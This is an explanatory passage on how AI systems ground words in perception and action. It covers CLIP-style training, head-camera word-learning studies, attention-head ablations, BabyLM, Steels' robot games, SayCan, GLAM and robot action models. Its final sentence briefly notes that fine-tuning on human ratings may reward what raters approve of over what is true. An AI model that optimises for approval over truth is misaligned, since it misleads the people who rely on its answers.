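The loss rewards only what helps tell the pairs in a batch apart. In this example, the word "mug" is enough to match the caption to the photo, so encoding the chip doesn't lower the loss unless the batch also contains an undamaged mug. The loss also treats every other caption in the batch as wrong, even one that fits the photo.

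### Feeding image patches to a language model

A contrastive model can score how well a caption fits a picture, but it can't write a caption or answer a question. In the second design, a language model writes the text and takes the image as part of its input.

A vision network cuts the image into small squares called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 256 patches. The network computes a vector for each patch, taking the surrounding patches into account. These vectors come from a different network and generally don't suit the language model, so a small extra network, which has two layers in the open model LLaVA, converts them. The language model then reads the converted vectors and the text vectors as one sequence.

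*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) notes that these "visual tokens" don't come from a fixed vocabulary as text tokens do, because a patch vector can take any values.

Training uses the same loss as ordinary text prediction, except that the model can now use the image too.

Suppose the text so far is "This is a" and the next word is "mug". The words alone give the model little to go on, so it can lower its surprisal only by using the patches that show the mug. If the text is "She drank her coffee from a", the model can make a good guess without looking at the picture, and the example does little to teach it what mugs look like. (A model that relies too much on the text may also describe objects that aren't in the picture.)

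Developers often combine the two designs. LLaVA takes its patch vectors from CLIP's image network, which has already learned from captions, so the visual information its language model receives is already partly organised by language.

### Training a model to point

A model can write "there is a chipped mug on the shelf" without having connected each phrase to the right part of the picture. To train this connection directly, developers use images in which people, or other programs, have marked the region that a phrase describes. The mark can take several forms:

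- **A box.** Four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of a rectangle around the object. A language model can write these as text or use special tokens for positions.
- **A point.** Two coordinates give one position on the object.
- **A mask.** Every pixel gets a yes or no, so the mask follows the object's outline. Writing out every pixel would be very slow, so the language model usually passes a vector to a separate network that draws the mask.

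Training then works much as before. If the model outputs coordinates as tokens, the loss is the surprisal of the correct tokens. If it outputs a mask, the loss compares the predicted pixels with the correct ones.

The standard measure for boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box around a mug is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. Many tests count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, and report the percentage of phrases for which the model's box is correct. IoU is calculated the same way for masks, using the pixels in each mask instead of those in each box. A point is correct if it lands on the object.

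A high score means more when the test pictures contain several objects of the same kind. If a picture has only one mug, a model can find "the chipped mug by the sink" from the word "mug" alone, whereas a picture with three mugs tests whether it uses the whole phrase. The test also needs some phrases that match nothing in the picture, because otherwise a model that always marks something will never be penalised for it.

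Wu, Ma and colleagues cite evidence that some vision-language models learn to locate objects without training on marked regions. Researchers can recover the locations by finding which parts of the image most influence the model's words. This makes sense given the training loss, since using the patches that show a mug helps the model write "mug".

### Learning words from one child's head camera

CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of images paired with captions, most of which people had written for those images. A child hears far fewer words, and much of the time nobody is naming what she is looking at. Psychologists have proposed that she learns what a word means by comparing the many situations in which she hears it, which is called cross-situational learning. The first time she hears "ball", it could mean many things, but over the many times she hears it, a ball is present more often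 than any particular shoe or chair.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether contrastive training could do this with real recordings. The researchers used 61 hours of video, about 1% of the child's waking hours, from a camera the child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. This gave them 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. One network learned to represent images using only the child's video. The researchers then trained the model to match frames with what people were saying at the time. The model represented each utterance as the average of its word vectors.

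In the main test, the model received a word and four frames from the child's video and had to choose the frame that matched. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs", where guessing would give 25%. The researchers also tested several other models for comparison:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% |
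| Trained with an image network that had learned nothing | 38.0% |
| Trained on the child's experience | 61.6% |
| CLIP | 66.7% |
| Classifier trained on thousands of hand-labelled frames | 81.6% |

The shuffled model had the same pictures and words, but its accuracy was close to chance, so the original model must have learned from which words and scenes occurred together. CLIP did only slightly better despite its much larger training set, partly because some frames are ambiguous. A frame labelled "floor", for example, usually shows other things too.

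The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. When tested on photographs of 64 kinds of object on a white background, it chose correctly 34.7% of the time, while CLIP scored 99.4%. The model got more than half of the trials right for only 16 of the 64 kinds.

The model mistakenly connected "hand" with sand because the people around the child mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand. A person pointing at the hand might have prevented this. Vong and colleagues also mapped the image regions that most affected the model's choices. For balls and cars, these regions were often on the object, but for cats and paper they were sometimes elsewhere.

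They acknowledge that the model differed from a child in several other ways. It learned from separate still frames, which makes verbs hard to learn. It went through the same recordings many times, and it received written words with the boundaries already marked, whereas a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. It also couldn't act, though it benefited from the child's choices about where to look and what to pick up.

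### More children and more hours

A result from one child could depend on that child's home. Vong and Lake therefore used speech recognition to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original one, and trained separate models for each child. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. They watched some of the videos from the child whose model scored lowest and noticed that the parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see.

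Accuracy on the first test rose surprisingly little, to 63.2%, with about 3.5 times as much video of the same child as the original study used.

Another follow-up, *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), describes a model that learned word meanings from one pass through the video, in the order the child experienced it, instead of repeated passes. However, the model stored past examples and trained on them again, and its stores were large compared with the whole recording.

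*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study so far, with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. It was designed to separate learning to see from learning which words go with what one sees. Some models used an image network trained on about 1.7 billion uncaptioned internet images, and others used one trained only on the children's video. Both groups of models learned words in the same way.

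The best model with the internet-trained network scored 81.6% on a test using stock photographs of 60 kinds of object. Models with the child-trained network scored far lower, though still above chance. The internet-trained network also did better on a test made from the children's own videos, so the stock photographs' resemblance to its training images may not be the only reason for its advantage. Both networks could sort the stock photographs into categories almost perfectly, but a gap appeared when the models had to learn words from cluttered scenes.

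Most of what people said did not help the model learn. Frank and colleagues used a Gemini model to rate each pair of frame and utterance, and it classified only 10% of the utterances as referring to something visible, though comparison with human ratings suggested the true figure was about 16%. Training on only the pairs in that 10% raised the best model's accuracy to 88.8%. Removing those pairs from the training data reduced accuracy dramatically, while removing the same number of other pairs slightly improved it.

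Cross-situational learning can therefore connect many nouns with pictures, as long as the learner can already see well and hears enough words for things in view. Whether children learn this way is less clear. The models improved steadily from the first few hours, while children seem to learn few words in their first year and then many in their second. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than the largest model in the study. Frank and colleagues suggest that children's later acceleration may come from growing memory, attention and social understanding, none of which is part of the models.

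### Finding the link inside a network

These tests measure whether a model connects words with scenes, but not how. Wu, Ma and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a setting simple enough to examine closely. They began with CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts also contain notes on what is happening, such as "runs to toy box" or "dog is barking".

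The researchers gave each word two tokens, one that appears only in the notes about the scene and one that appears only in speech. The model receives the two tokens for "book" as arbitrary numbers, so it can't tell from the numbers that they are related. If the scene's "book" helps the model predict the spoken "book", it must have learned the connection from how people use the two.

Researchers trained small language models from scratch to predict the next token, repeating each experiment with five random starting points. They then tested 100 common nouns in short contexts that had not appeared in training. In one, a written note describes the child asking for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model should assign a higher probability to "book" as the next spoken word than it would if the note had mentioned a toy.

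The measure is called grounding information gain. For a word *v*, it is

G(*v*) = average over contexts *c* and other words *u* of [ *s*(*v* spoken | *c* with *u* in the scene) − *s*(*v* spoken | *c* with *v* in the scene) ]

where *s* is surprisal. Each word had 10 contexts, and the researchers compared the matching scene with 99 mismatched ones in each.

For example, take one context and two mismatched scenes. Suppose the model gives the spoken word "book" a probability of 0.08 when the scene contains a book, 0.01 when it contains a toy and 0.02 when it contains a box. The surprisals are 2.53, 4.61 and 3.91. The surprisals for the mismatched scenes are higher than for the matching one by 2.08 and 1.39, and the gain is the average of these differences, about 1.73. If the scene made no difference to the word's probability, the gain would be zero.

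The gain grew throughout training in transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Surprisal kept falling when the scene matched but stopped falling early when it didn't.

### Is it more than co-occurrence?

A model could get a positive gain just because the two tokens for "book" often occur near each other. To test this, Wu, Ma and colleagues divided the training data into stretches of 512 tokens and, for each noun, counted how many stretches contained both of its tokens. They then measured how much of the variation in gain between nouns these counts explained.

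Early in training, the co-occurrence counts explained an increasing share of the gain. Later they explained less, even though the gain continued to grow. The researchers conclude that the models first rely on simple co-occurrence and then learn something richer.

The result is evidence against a model that only tracks co-occurrence counts, but weaker evidence about what the model uses instead. Common pairs might reach a high gain first and rarer pairs catch up later. The counts would then explain less of the difference between nouns, even if the models had learned every pair from co-occurrence. The counts also ignore word order and distance, which a model could use.

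LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older type of network, did not learn the connection. The co-occurrence counts explained more and more of the small differences between nouns, but the gain barely grew. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size set of numbers. Wu, Ma and colleagues think it has no good way to look back for a particular earlier token. A transformer can do this through attention, which lets each position draw information directly from earlier positions.

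Mamba-2, a newer network that, like an LSTM, carries a running summary forward, did learn the connection, so a network can learn it even while compressing the past. The experiments covered only four-layer LSTMs, and a larger or differently built one might do better.

### Switching off attention heads

A transformer's attention consists of many components called heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. In a 12-layer transformer, Wu, Ma and colleagues looked for two kinds of head that earlier research had described. Gather heads move information from nearby tokens to the position of the scene's "book". Aggregate heads then carry it to the position just before the spoken "book", where the model predicts the next word.

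A head's saliency combines how strongly it attends to a token with how much that attention affects the loss. A head counted as an aggregate head if at least 30% of its saliency ran from the scene token to the position of the prediction. Most aggregate heads were in the middle of the network, around layers 7 and 8.

The researchers then set the output of these heads to zero and measured the surprisal of the correct word. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

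| Training steps | Aggregate heads (average) | No heads off | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.07 | 9.34 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 5,000 | 2.28 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.09 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.71 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

After 20,000 training steps, switching off about seven aggregate heads raised the model's surprisal at the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off random heads left it almost unchanged at 4.76. If surprisal is measured in natural logarithms, this increase means the correct word's probability fell by more than half. The effect was absent at the start of training and grew as more aggregate heads appeared.

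Some damage was likely because the researchers chose heads that already seemed to affect the prediction. But it wasn't guaranteed, since they chose the gather heads in a similar way and switching those off didn't raise surprisal (it was 4.69 at 20,000 steps). The result shows that the model uses the information about the scene.

### From written scenes to photographs

The "environment" in this experiment consists of notes that someone typed. The model receives only another arbitrary token for a book, much like the learner who looks up one unfamiliar Chinese word and finds another. It has in effect learned to translate between two vocabularies. Wu, Ma and colleagues accept that this part of their work can be read as a study of how models bind symbols to one another, which the five-way classification calls relational grounding. The translation is also easier to learn because the people who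 produced the two vocabularies use "book" in similar ways in both.

They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and question-and-answer conversations about them. The image network, DINOv2, had trained only on images, so its vectors contained no information from captions, as CLIP's would have. The language model received the patch vectors directly and again learned from scratch.

An image generator created the mismatched scenes by repainting the region containing the object, so a photograph of a book, for example, could keep its background but lose the book. The model again gave the correct word a higher probability when the object was present, and co-occurrence again explained less of this gain as training continued. The effect was smaller than with written scenes.

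For this version, a head counted as an aggregate head if at least 70% of its image saliency came from patches inside the object's box. After 300,000 steps, switching off about 34 such heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. At a 90% threshold, about 13 heads qualified, and switching them off raised surprisal to 8.40, compared with 7.87 for random heads.

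The replication shows that the effect does not depend entirely on written scenes. However, the model was still very bad at naming things: its surprisal of 7.69, if calculated with natural logarithms, corresponds to a probability of less than one in a thousand for the correct word. The experiment shows how a link between images and words can begin, but in a model far weaker than those in use. Wu, Ma and colleagues found heads with the same pattern in LLaVA, a full-sized vision-language model, but did not systematically switch them off in that model.

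The photographs also don't settle whether "book" refers to books, since Coelho Mollo and Millière's doubts about CLIP apply here too.

### Do images help a model learn what words mean?

If pictures tell a model something that text doesn't, a model that trains on both should learn words faster. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023), in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, tested this by training models on between 4,300 and 2.1 million captioned images. The largest set contained about 50 million tokens. They compared several kinds of training:

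- **Text only:** the model predicts each word of the captions and never receives the images.
- **Images with single words:** the researchers split each caption into separate words and used each as a label for the image. The model learns nothing about which words occur together in sentences.
- **Images with full captions:** the model can learn from both sources.

Some of the image-based models used contrastive training like CLIP's. Others used GIT, which puts image vectors in front of the text, or Flamingo, which feeds a summary of the image into the language model's layers.

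The tests measured what the models had learned about words. One compared the models' vectors with people's judgements of how related two words are. Another checked whether a simple classifier could use a word's vector to predict features of what the word names, such as that apples are edible.

With little data, contrastive training on images and single words beat text-only training on both of these tests. With 50 million tokens, text-only training did as well or better. Training on images and single words did worse than text-only training at every scale relevant to the comparison on two other tests, which involved predicting a word's part of speech and how two words are related, such as whether they are synonyms or opposites.

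Images helped most with concrete nouns. Models trained on images and single words did worse than text-only models on verbs, probably because a still image doesn't show much of an action. Colour words were also difficult. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that people treat "red" and "blue" as members of one category, while the image-based models mostly captured how different the colours look.

Most surprisingly, combining the two sources brought little benefit. Contrastive models did worse with full captions than with single words. GIT with full captions behaved almost exactly like a text-only model, and Flamingo did no better than text alone on most tests. In tests of whole sentences, such as whether a model preferred "Wear your shoes" to "Eat your shoes", no image-based model did better than its text-only counterpart.

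Two features of the experiment affect how far we can generalise from it. The text consisted of captions, which describe visible things more than most writing does, so the text-only models may have had less to gain from pictures. But the image-based models had an advantage that counting captions leaves out, because their image network had already learned from a large collection of unlabelled images.

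### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM challenge is an annual competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a person hears while growing up. In 2024, the organisers added a track for models that also learn from images. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in that track beat the organisers' baseline models.

The next year's track received one entry, BitMar, which also failed to beat them. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, give these scores, in which a human-likeness score measures things such as whether a model finds the same words difficult as human readers do:

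| Model | Learned from | Language tests | Human-likeness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (best average) | Text | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2 | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GIT | Text and images | 54.7 | 7.6 | 31.1 |
| Flamingo | Text and images | 55.8 | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| BitMar | Text and images | 49.0 | −9.3 | 19.9 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the image-based models. The organisers built all the models except BitMar. The image-based ones had the same limit of 100 million words, but half of those words were captions, which left less room for conversation, stories and other kinds of text. GIT and Flamingo scored about the same as GPT-2 on the language tests, and most of the gap in their averages came from the human-likeness scores.

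Researchers have since found better ways to combine text and images. Charpentier and colleagues gave an award to a workshop paper whose models adjust how much they use the image for each token and outperform the organisers' models. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* also reports models that outperform earlier ones. It confirms that learning from images tends to make models worse at grammar, and finds that averaging such a model's parameters with those of a text-only model can reduce the problem.

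In its fourth round, BabyLM (2026) dropped the separate track and let entrants use images in the main competition. One entry used images only to set the starting vectors for some of its words, then trained on text as usual. According to *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026), this raised its overall score from 37.91 to 39.63 and helped the model learn, for example, that bananas are yellow. Adding artificial visual information for more words raised the score to 40.62, fifth in the ten-million-word category. Images can therefore help at this scale, but the gain was small. *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026) at NeurIPS launches the BabyVLM Challenge, a new competition for models that learn from images and text.

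### Why the benefit shrinks with more text

This is partly because text eventually supplies much of the same information as images. In a very small amount of training text, "mug" may never appear near "cup", and a few photographs can show the model that the two things look alike. After millions of sentences, both words have appeared beside "coffee", "handle" and "sip", so photographs add less to the model's knowledge of how the words are related.

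The two sources teach different things, though. Zhuang and colleagues found that models trained on images with single words related words quite differently from models trained on text, even when both matched human judgments about equally well. A model that combined the two sources properly should therefore do better than a model trained on either alone, so current models probably fail to combine them partly because of how they are trained. If the preceding words already make "mug" likely, the image can reduce the loss only a little, so training does little to strengthen the connection between the word and the picture. This would explain why GIT ended up so similar to a text-only model.

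The tests also matter, because most of those Zhuang and colleagues used, and all the language tests in BabyLM, measure relational knowledge or grammar. These tests don't measure whether a model can pick out a mug in a photograph, which a text-only model can't do.

Frank and colleagues used the same children's recordings to measure both abilities, choosing the right picture and judging which words are related. Word2vec, trained only on the transcribed speech, agreed more closely than the model that learned from video with people's judgements of how related nouns are (correlations of 0.45 and 0.31), although the video model captured something that word2vec missed. Including utterances about things out of view made the video model worse at choosing the right picture but better at judging which words are related.

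## What does acting in an environment add to a model's words?

A model that learns from captioned photographs depends on pictures other people took. It can't pick up a mug to find out how heavy it is, or ask for one and see what it is given. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that a learner can't fully learn a language without doing such things.

### Five world scopes

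Bisk and colleagues rank learners by how much of the world they can access, in five levels that they call world scopes. They illustrate the first four with the question "Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana?"

| World scope | What the learner has | What it might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Corpus | A small, curated collection of text | Oranges and baseballs are both things people hold |
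| 2. Internet | Almost everything people have written | Oranges and baseballs both roll |
| 3. Perception | Images, sound and touch as well | An orange is softer than a baseball |
| 4. Embodiment | The ability to act | The two feel alike in the hand, but only the orange peels |
| 5. Social | Other people to deal with | How a friend reacts to the word "lame" |

"Experience Grounds Language" also gives a test for each of the higher levels. A learner doesn't count as using perception if it could succeed without it. It doesn't count as embodied if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. It doesn't count as social unless it needs a person's cooperation to reach its goals.

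To show why watching is not enough, Bisk and colleagues ask whether a ceramic plate or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They expect a learner that has only watched videos to fail, because it has never thrown anything and seen how weight and shape affect the flight. Suppose every frisbee in the videos is round and brightly coloured. A learner can't tell from the videos which property keeps a frisbee in the air, but if it can act, it can test its guess by throwing a round white one.

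This is a good argument for letting a learner experiment, but a weaker one against learning by watching, since the learner could also see a video of someone else throwing a white frisbee. Acting mainly lets a learner choose the evidence it needs instead of waiting to come across it.

People write about what happened when they threw plates, so a model may learn some of this from text alone. In 2020, Bisk and colleagues thought that training on more text was bringing diminishing returns. In one of their examples, a driver chooses a compact parking space because "it" looked big enough, or because "it" looked small enough. "It" is the space in the first case and the car in the second. Text-only models had trouble with such sentences then, but current models handle them easily.

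Some researchers think the ability to act is not enough to ground a model's words. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that the body is more than a physical form and is the basis of all human experience, so symbols must be grounded in an embodied agent's experience. Bisk and colleagues ask for less, and accept agents in simulated houses and mazes as a start.

### Robots that invent their own words

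Luc Steels, a computer scientist, had already built robots that learned words by using them with one another. He describes a colour guessing game in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008). The robots start with no words and no colour categories. A round goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with coloured samples on it. One of them, at random, becomes the speaker and picks a sample.
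2. The speaker looks for a colour category that fits this sample and none of the others. If it has none, it creates one based on the sample's colour.
3. The speaker says its word for the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer finds the category that it links to this word and points to the sample that fits.
5. The round succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the speaker's sample.

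Each robot keeps a score for every link between a word and a category. After a success, the robot raises the score of the link it used and lowers the scores of competing links. After a failure, it lowers the score of the link it used. Suppose the hearer links "wabado" to red with a score of 0.50 and to orange with a score of 0.45, and scores change by 0.1 at a time. The speaker means orange, but the hearer points to the red sample. The hearer's score for red falls to 0.40, so it tries orange the next time it hears the word. If that works, orange rises to 0.55 and red falls to 0.30.

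Agents use a word more when it succeeds, which makes it succeed more often. In a population of 20 agents, this feedback led to a shared vocabulary and almost total success. Robots also score their categories this way. Agents that sorted colours without talking about them also learned to tell the samples apart, but their categories differed more between agents, so talking changed how the agents divided up the colours as well as what they called them.

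The game also gives some reason to think the words are about the samples. The two robots see a sample from different positions and get different camera readings, but the hearer succeeds only if it points to the right physical object. As with Harnad's castaway and her mushrooms, the correction depends on the object itself.

Steels claimed that experiments like this had solved the symbol grounding problem, which he didn't think earlier robots had done. Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s, could follow an instruction to approach a pyramid in the next room, but its designers had programmed in the meaning of "pyramid", as Winograd had done with "block" in SHRDLU. Later robots learned words from examples, but people still chose the words and the examples. In the colour game, the robots came up with both the words and the categories.

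The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that people could play the same game sitting around a table, so it didn't seem to require much of a body. Steels replied that players still need to see and point. He added that in another experiment, robots standing in different places had developed words that marked whose point of view they were using, as "your left" and "my left" do.

A more serious problem is that people designed the game, including its goal and its scoring rules. Steels himself says that a distinction is meaningful only if it matters to someone, as the colour of a mushroom does if it shows which ones are poisonous. For the robots, colours matter only because the designers made success depend on them. (Evolution set many human goals in a similar way, so this may not be decisive.)

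The experiment also covers only a small part of language. *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* identifies the step from labels for things to relations among symbols, which Harnad illustrated with "zebra", as the one that most needs research. By 2012, in the talk *Tackling the symbol grounding problem*, Steels had a more modest view, that some aspects of the problem were solved and others were not.

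### SayCan: choosing steps that a robot can carry out

With large language models, robots did not have to learn vocabulary from scratch. By 2022, a model could suggest sensible ways to clean up a spilled drink, but it had no information about what a particular robot could do in a particular kitchen. It might suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there wasn't one.

In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) addressed this with SayCan, which gives the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short description. To choose the next step, it multiplies two probabilities for each skill:

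score = P(the step is right | instruction) × P(the robot succeeds | current scene)

The language model computes the first probability by scoring the skill's description as a continuation of the text. A separate network estimates the second probability from the robot's camera image.

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" There is a sponge on the counter, but no vacuum cleaner in the room. With invented numbers, the scores might be:

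| Step | Right step? | Will it succeed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the vacuum cleaner | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The language model scores the vacuum cleaner higher, but the robot picks up the sponge. SayCan then adds this step to the text and scores all the skills again, repeating until "done" scores highest.

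The network learns its estimates through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. The reward here is 1 if the robot completes the skill and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected reward is the probability of success. If the robot succeeds in 80 of 100 similar situations, the estimate should be about 0.8.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a copy of an office kitchen. It chose a correct plan for 84% of them and successfully carried out 74% of all the instructions. Without the estimates of success, only 67% of the plans were correct. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where correct plans fell from 64% to 18%. In the real kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 81% of the instructions and successfully carried out 60%.

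The estimates helped the robot, but the language model did not learn from them because its parameters stayed fixed. SayCan also had no direct way to report a failed step to the model.

### GLAM: learning from reward in a text world

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model itself on the results of its actions. They call their method GLAM, for "grounded language models". They aimed for what they call functional grounding, in which a system's internal processing of symbols lets it predict and control what happens in its environment.

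The environment was BabyAI-Text, a simulated room that the model receives only as written descriptions. At each step, the model gets a goal, such as going to a particular object, and a description of what is in view. It then chooses one of six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop or toggle. The probability of choosing command *a* is the probability the language model gives to its words, divided by the total for all the commands:

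P(*a*) = P(words of *a* | prompt) / Σ P(words of each command | prompt)

For example, if the model gives "go forward" a probability of 0.02 and the other five commands 0.02 in total, it goes forward half the time. It receives a reward only when it reaches the goal, and training then makes the commands that led there more probable.

Carta and colleagues used a version of Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters, a small model by current standards. It succeeded at 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. The same network without pretraining on text was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Pretraining on text therefore helped the model learn much faster from reward.

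They then changed the words without any further training:

| Change | Result after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New nouns, such as "tree" | No loss | |
| Invented names, such as "faze dax" | Success rate 13% lower | |
| Synonyms for the commands | 12% success | 1% before training |
| A new task: picking up two objects in order | 12% success | 7% before training |
| French, on the simplest task | 2% success | 30% for random commands |

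Carta and colleagues take the results for nouns as evidence that the model had grounded the words for directions and distances. This seems right, but the model could match the name in the goal to the same name in the description and move towards that object without learning anything about a "faze dax".

The synonyms are a harder test. The model usually failed when "move ahead" replaced "go forward", so learning what one phrase does evidently taught it little about that phrase's synonyms. Carta and colleagues suggest that it had become too closely fitted to the original commands.

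They also compared learning from reward with learning by imitation. On the simplest task, the reward-trained model succeeded 82% of the time. A model that imitated a program with a perfect record succeeded 73% of the time, and one that imitated the reward-trained model succeeded 69% of the time. With invented names, the three scored 74%, 63% and 70%, in the same order. This supports the claim that models learn more by acting than by imitating, though the differences are modest and the imitators' scores are uncertain by about seven or eight percentage points.

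### From an instruction to a motor command

The language models in SayCan and GLAM both chose from a fixed list of written options. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly. A well-documented example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of the same name. Suppose the instruction is to peel vegetables and the next step is "pick up the peeler":

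1. A vision network turns the images from up to four cameras into vectors, including some images from the previous few seconds. Another part of the model does the same for the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters processes these vectors together with the words of the instruction.
3. A smaller network, called the action expert, uses the vision-language model's internal vectors to plan 50 small movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes.
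4. A simple controller turns the planned movements into motor commands. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the company's robots, and plans again from new images.

The model learns partly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Training makes the recorded movements more probable given the images and the instruction, much as ordinary language-model training makes the next token more probable given the preceding text.

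Starting from random numbers lets the action expert learn several ways to do the same thing. If some people reach around the left side of a bottle and others around the right, a network that learned the average of the two paths would knock the bottle over.

Unlike SayCan's, this training also changes the part of the model that processes words. The vision-language model has to predict tokens that encode the robot's movements, so its vectors for "pick up the peeler" have to contain information useful for picking one up.

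The model learns mostly from recordings rather than from its own trial and error. The recordings include failed attempts, some of them by earlier versions of the model, and people label them for quality and mistakes. When the model is used, its prompt always specifies the highest quality and no mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested how much such labels matter by training models to fold laundry. The models kept improving as the researchers added worse recordings labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, but without the labels, more data could make the models worse. Failures can therefore be useful training data, but the model needs a way to distinguish them from successes.

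### Do robots follow the words or the scene?

Robots now work fairly well in places they haven't encountered before. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions. It followed most of them and did much better than the company's earlier models. They report success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data and 60% to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also admit that it is hard to be sure which tasks are new because there is so much training data.

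In the results on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page, new instructions reduced the model's performance much less than new movements did. Its average progress on a task was 0.83 under familiar conditions, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 with new instructions, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 when the task needed new movements.

A robot can complete a task without using the instruction. If every recording of a dirty table shows someone clearing it, a model can learn to clear dirty tables regardless of the instruction. Image captions cause the opposite problem. When the preceding words make "mug" likely, a model can predict it without relying much on the picture.

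One way to check whether a robot model follows its instructions is to ask for something that the scene doesn't suggest. In Ai and colleagues' training data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers then asked the model π0.7 to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though they had only collected recordings of the reverse. Earlier models struggled, while π0.7 did much better on both tasks.

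For the microwave task, π0.7 needed a second model that generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later if the robot is following the instruction. These pictures also helped with unusual descriptions, such as "the object I would use to eat soup". The picture generator had learned from a large collection of web images and videos, which contained many more examples than the robot recordings.

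In other tests, words had little effect on what robots did. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites LIBERO-PRO, a simulated test designed to detect memorisation. Its designers found that models that scored above 90% on the original version could score zero when the objects, their positions or the instructions changed. Some models made the same movements even when the instruction was replaced with nonsense. These models were older than π0.7, but the result shows why a high success rate on familiar tasks is poor evidence that a robot understands its instructions.

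*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) recommends measuring separately whether a robot chose the right object and whether it handled it successfully. A single success rate doesn't show whether a robot failed because it chose the wrong mug or because it handled the right one badly. The paper also suggests training that penalises a robot for choosing the wrong object, even if it picks that object up perfectly.

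The newest robots can do more, but their makers have published less about this question. In July 2026, Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind announced a model that controls a humanoid robot's whole body (*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). When told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", the robot walks to a table, picks up the can and carries it to the shelf. A separate planning model breaks longer tasks into steps and, unlike SayCan, checks whether each step has worked. The announcement gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the robot would choose the right bin from several. Google has since released Gemini 4 versions for robots.

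### Do language models need world models or experience of their own?

Some leading researchers think that language models lack something that more text can't provide. Yann LeCun argues that they need a world model, which predicts what will happen if an agent takes a particular action:

next state = *f*(current state, action)

With a good world model, a robot could compare the likely results of several movements before making any of them. LeCun thinks predicting tokens is the wrong way to learn a world model. He would rather train models on video and have them predict abstract features of what comes next, not every pixel. In 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has received about 50 times as much data through her eyes as the largest language models receive from text. However, people born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn a great deal about the world, so the amount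 of it can't be what matters most.

Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, called language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*. She wants models that can generate consistent three-dimensional worlds and predict how actions change them.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a model trained on human judgements can't go far beyond what people already know. If raters judge a cake recipe by reading it, training favours recipes that look good to them. If someone bakes and eats the cake, the feedback depends on how the cake turned out. Feedback from real results is a solution to the problem that fine-tuning may select for what raters approve of instead of what is true.

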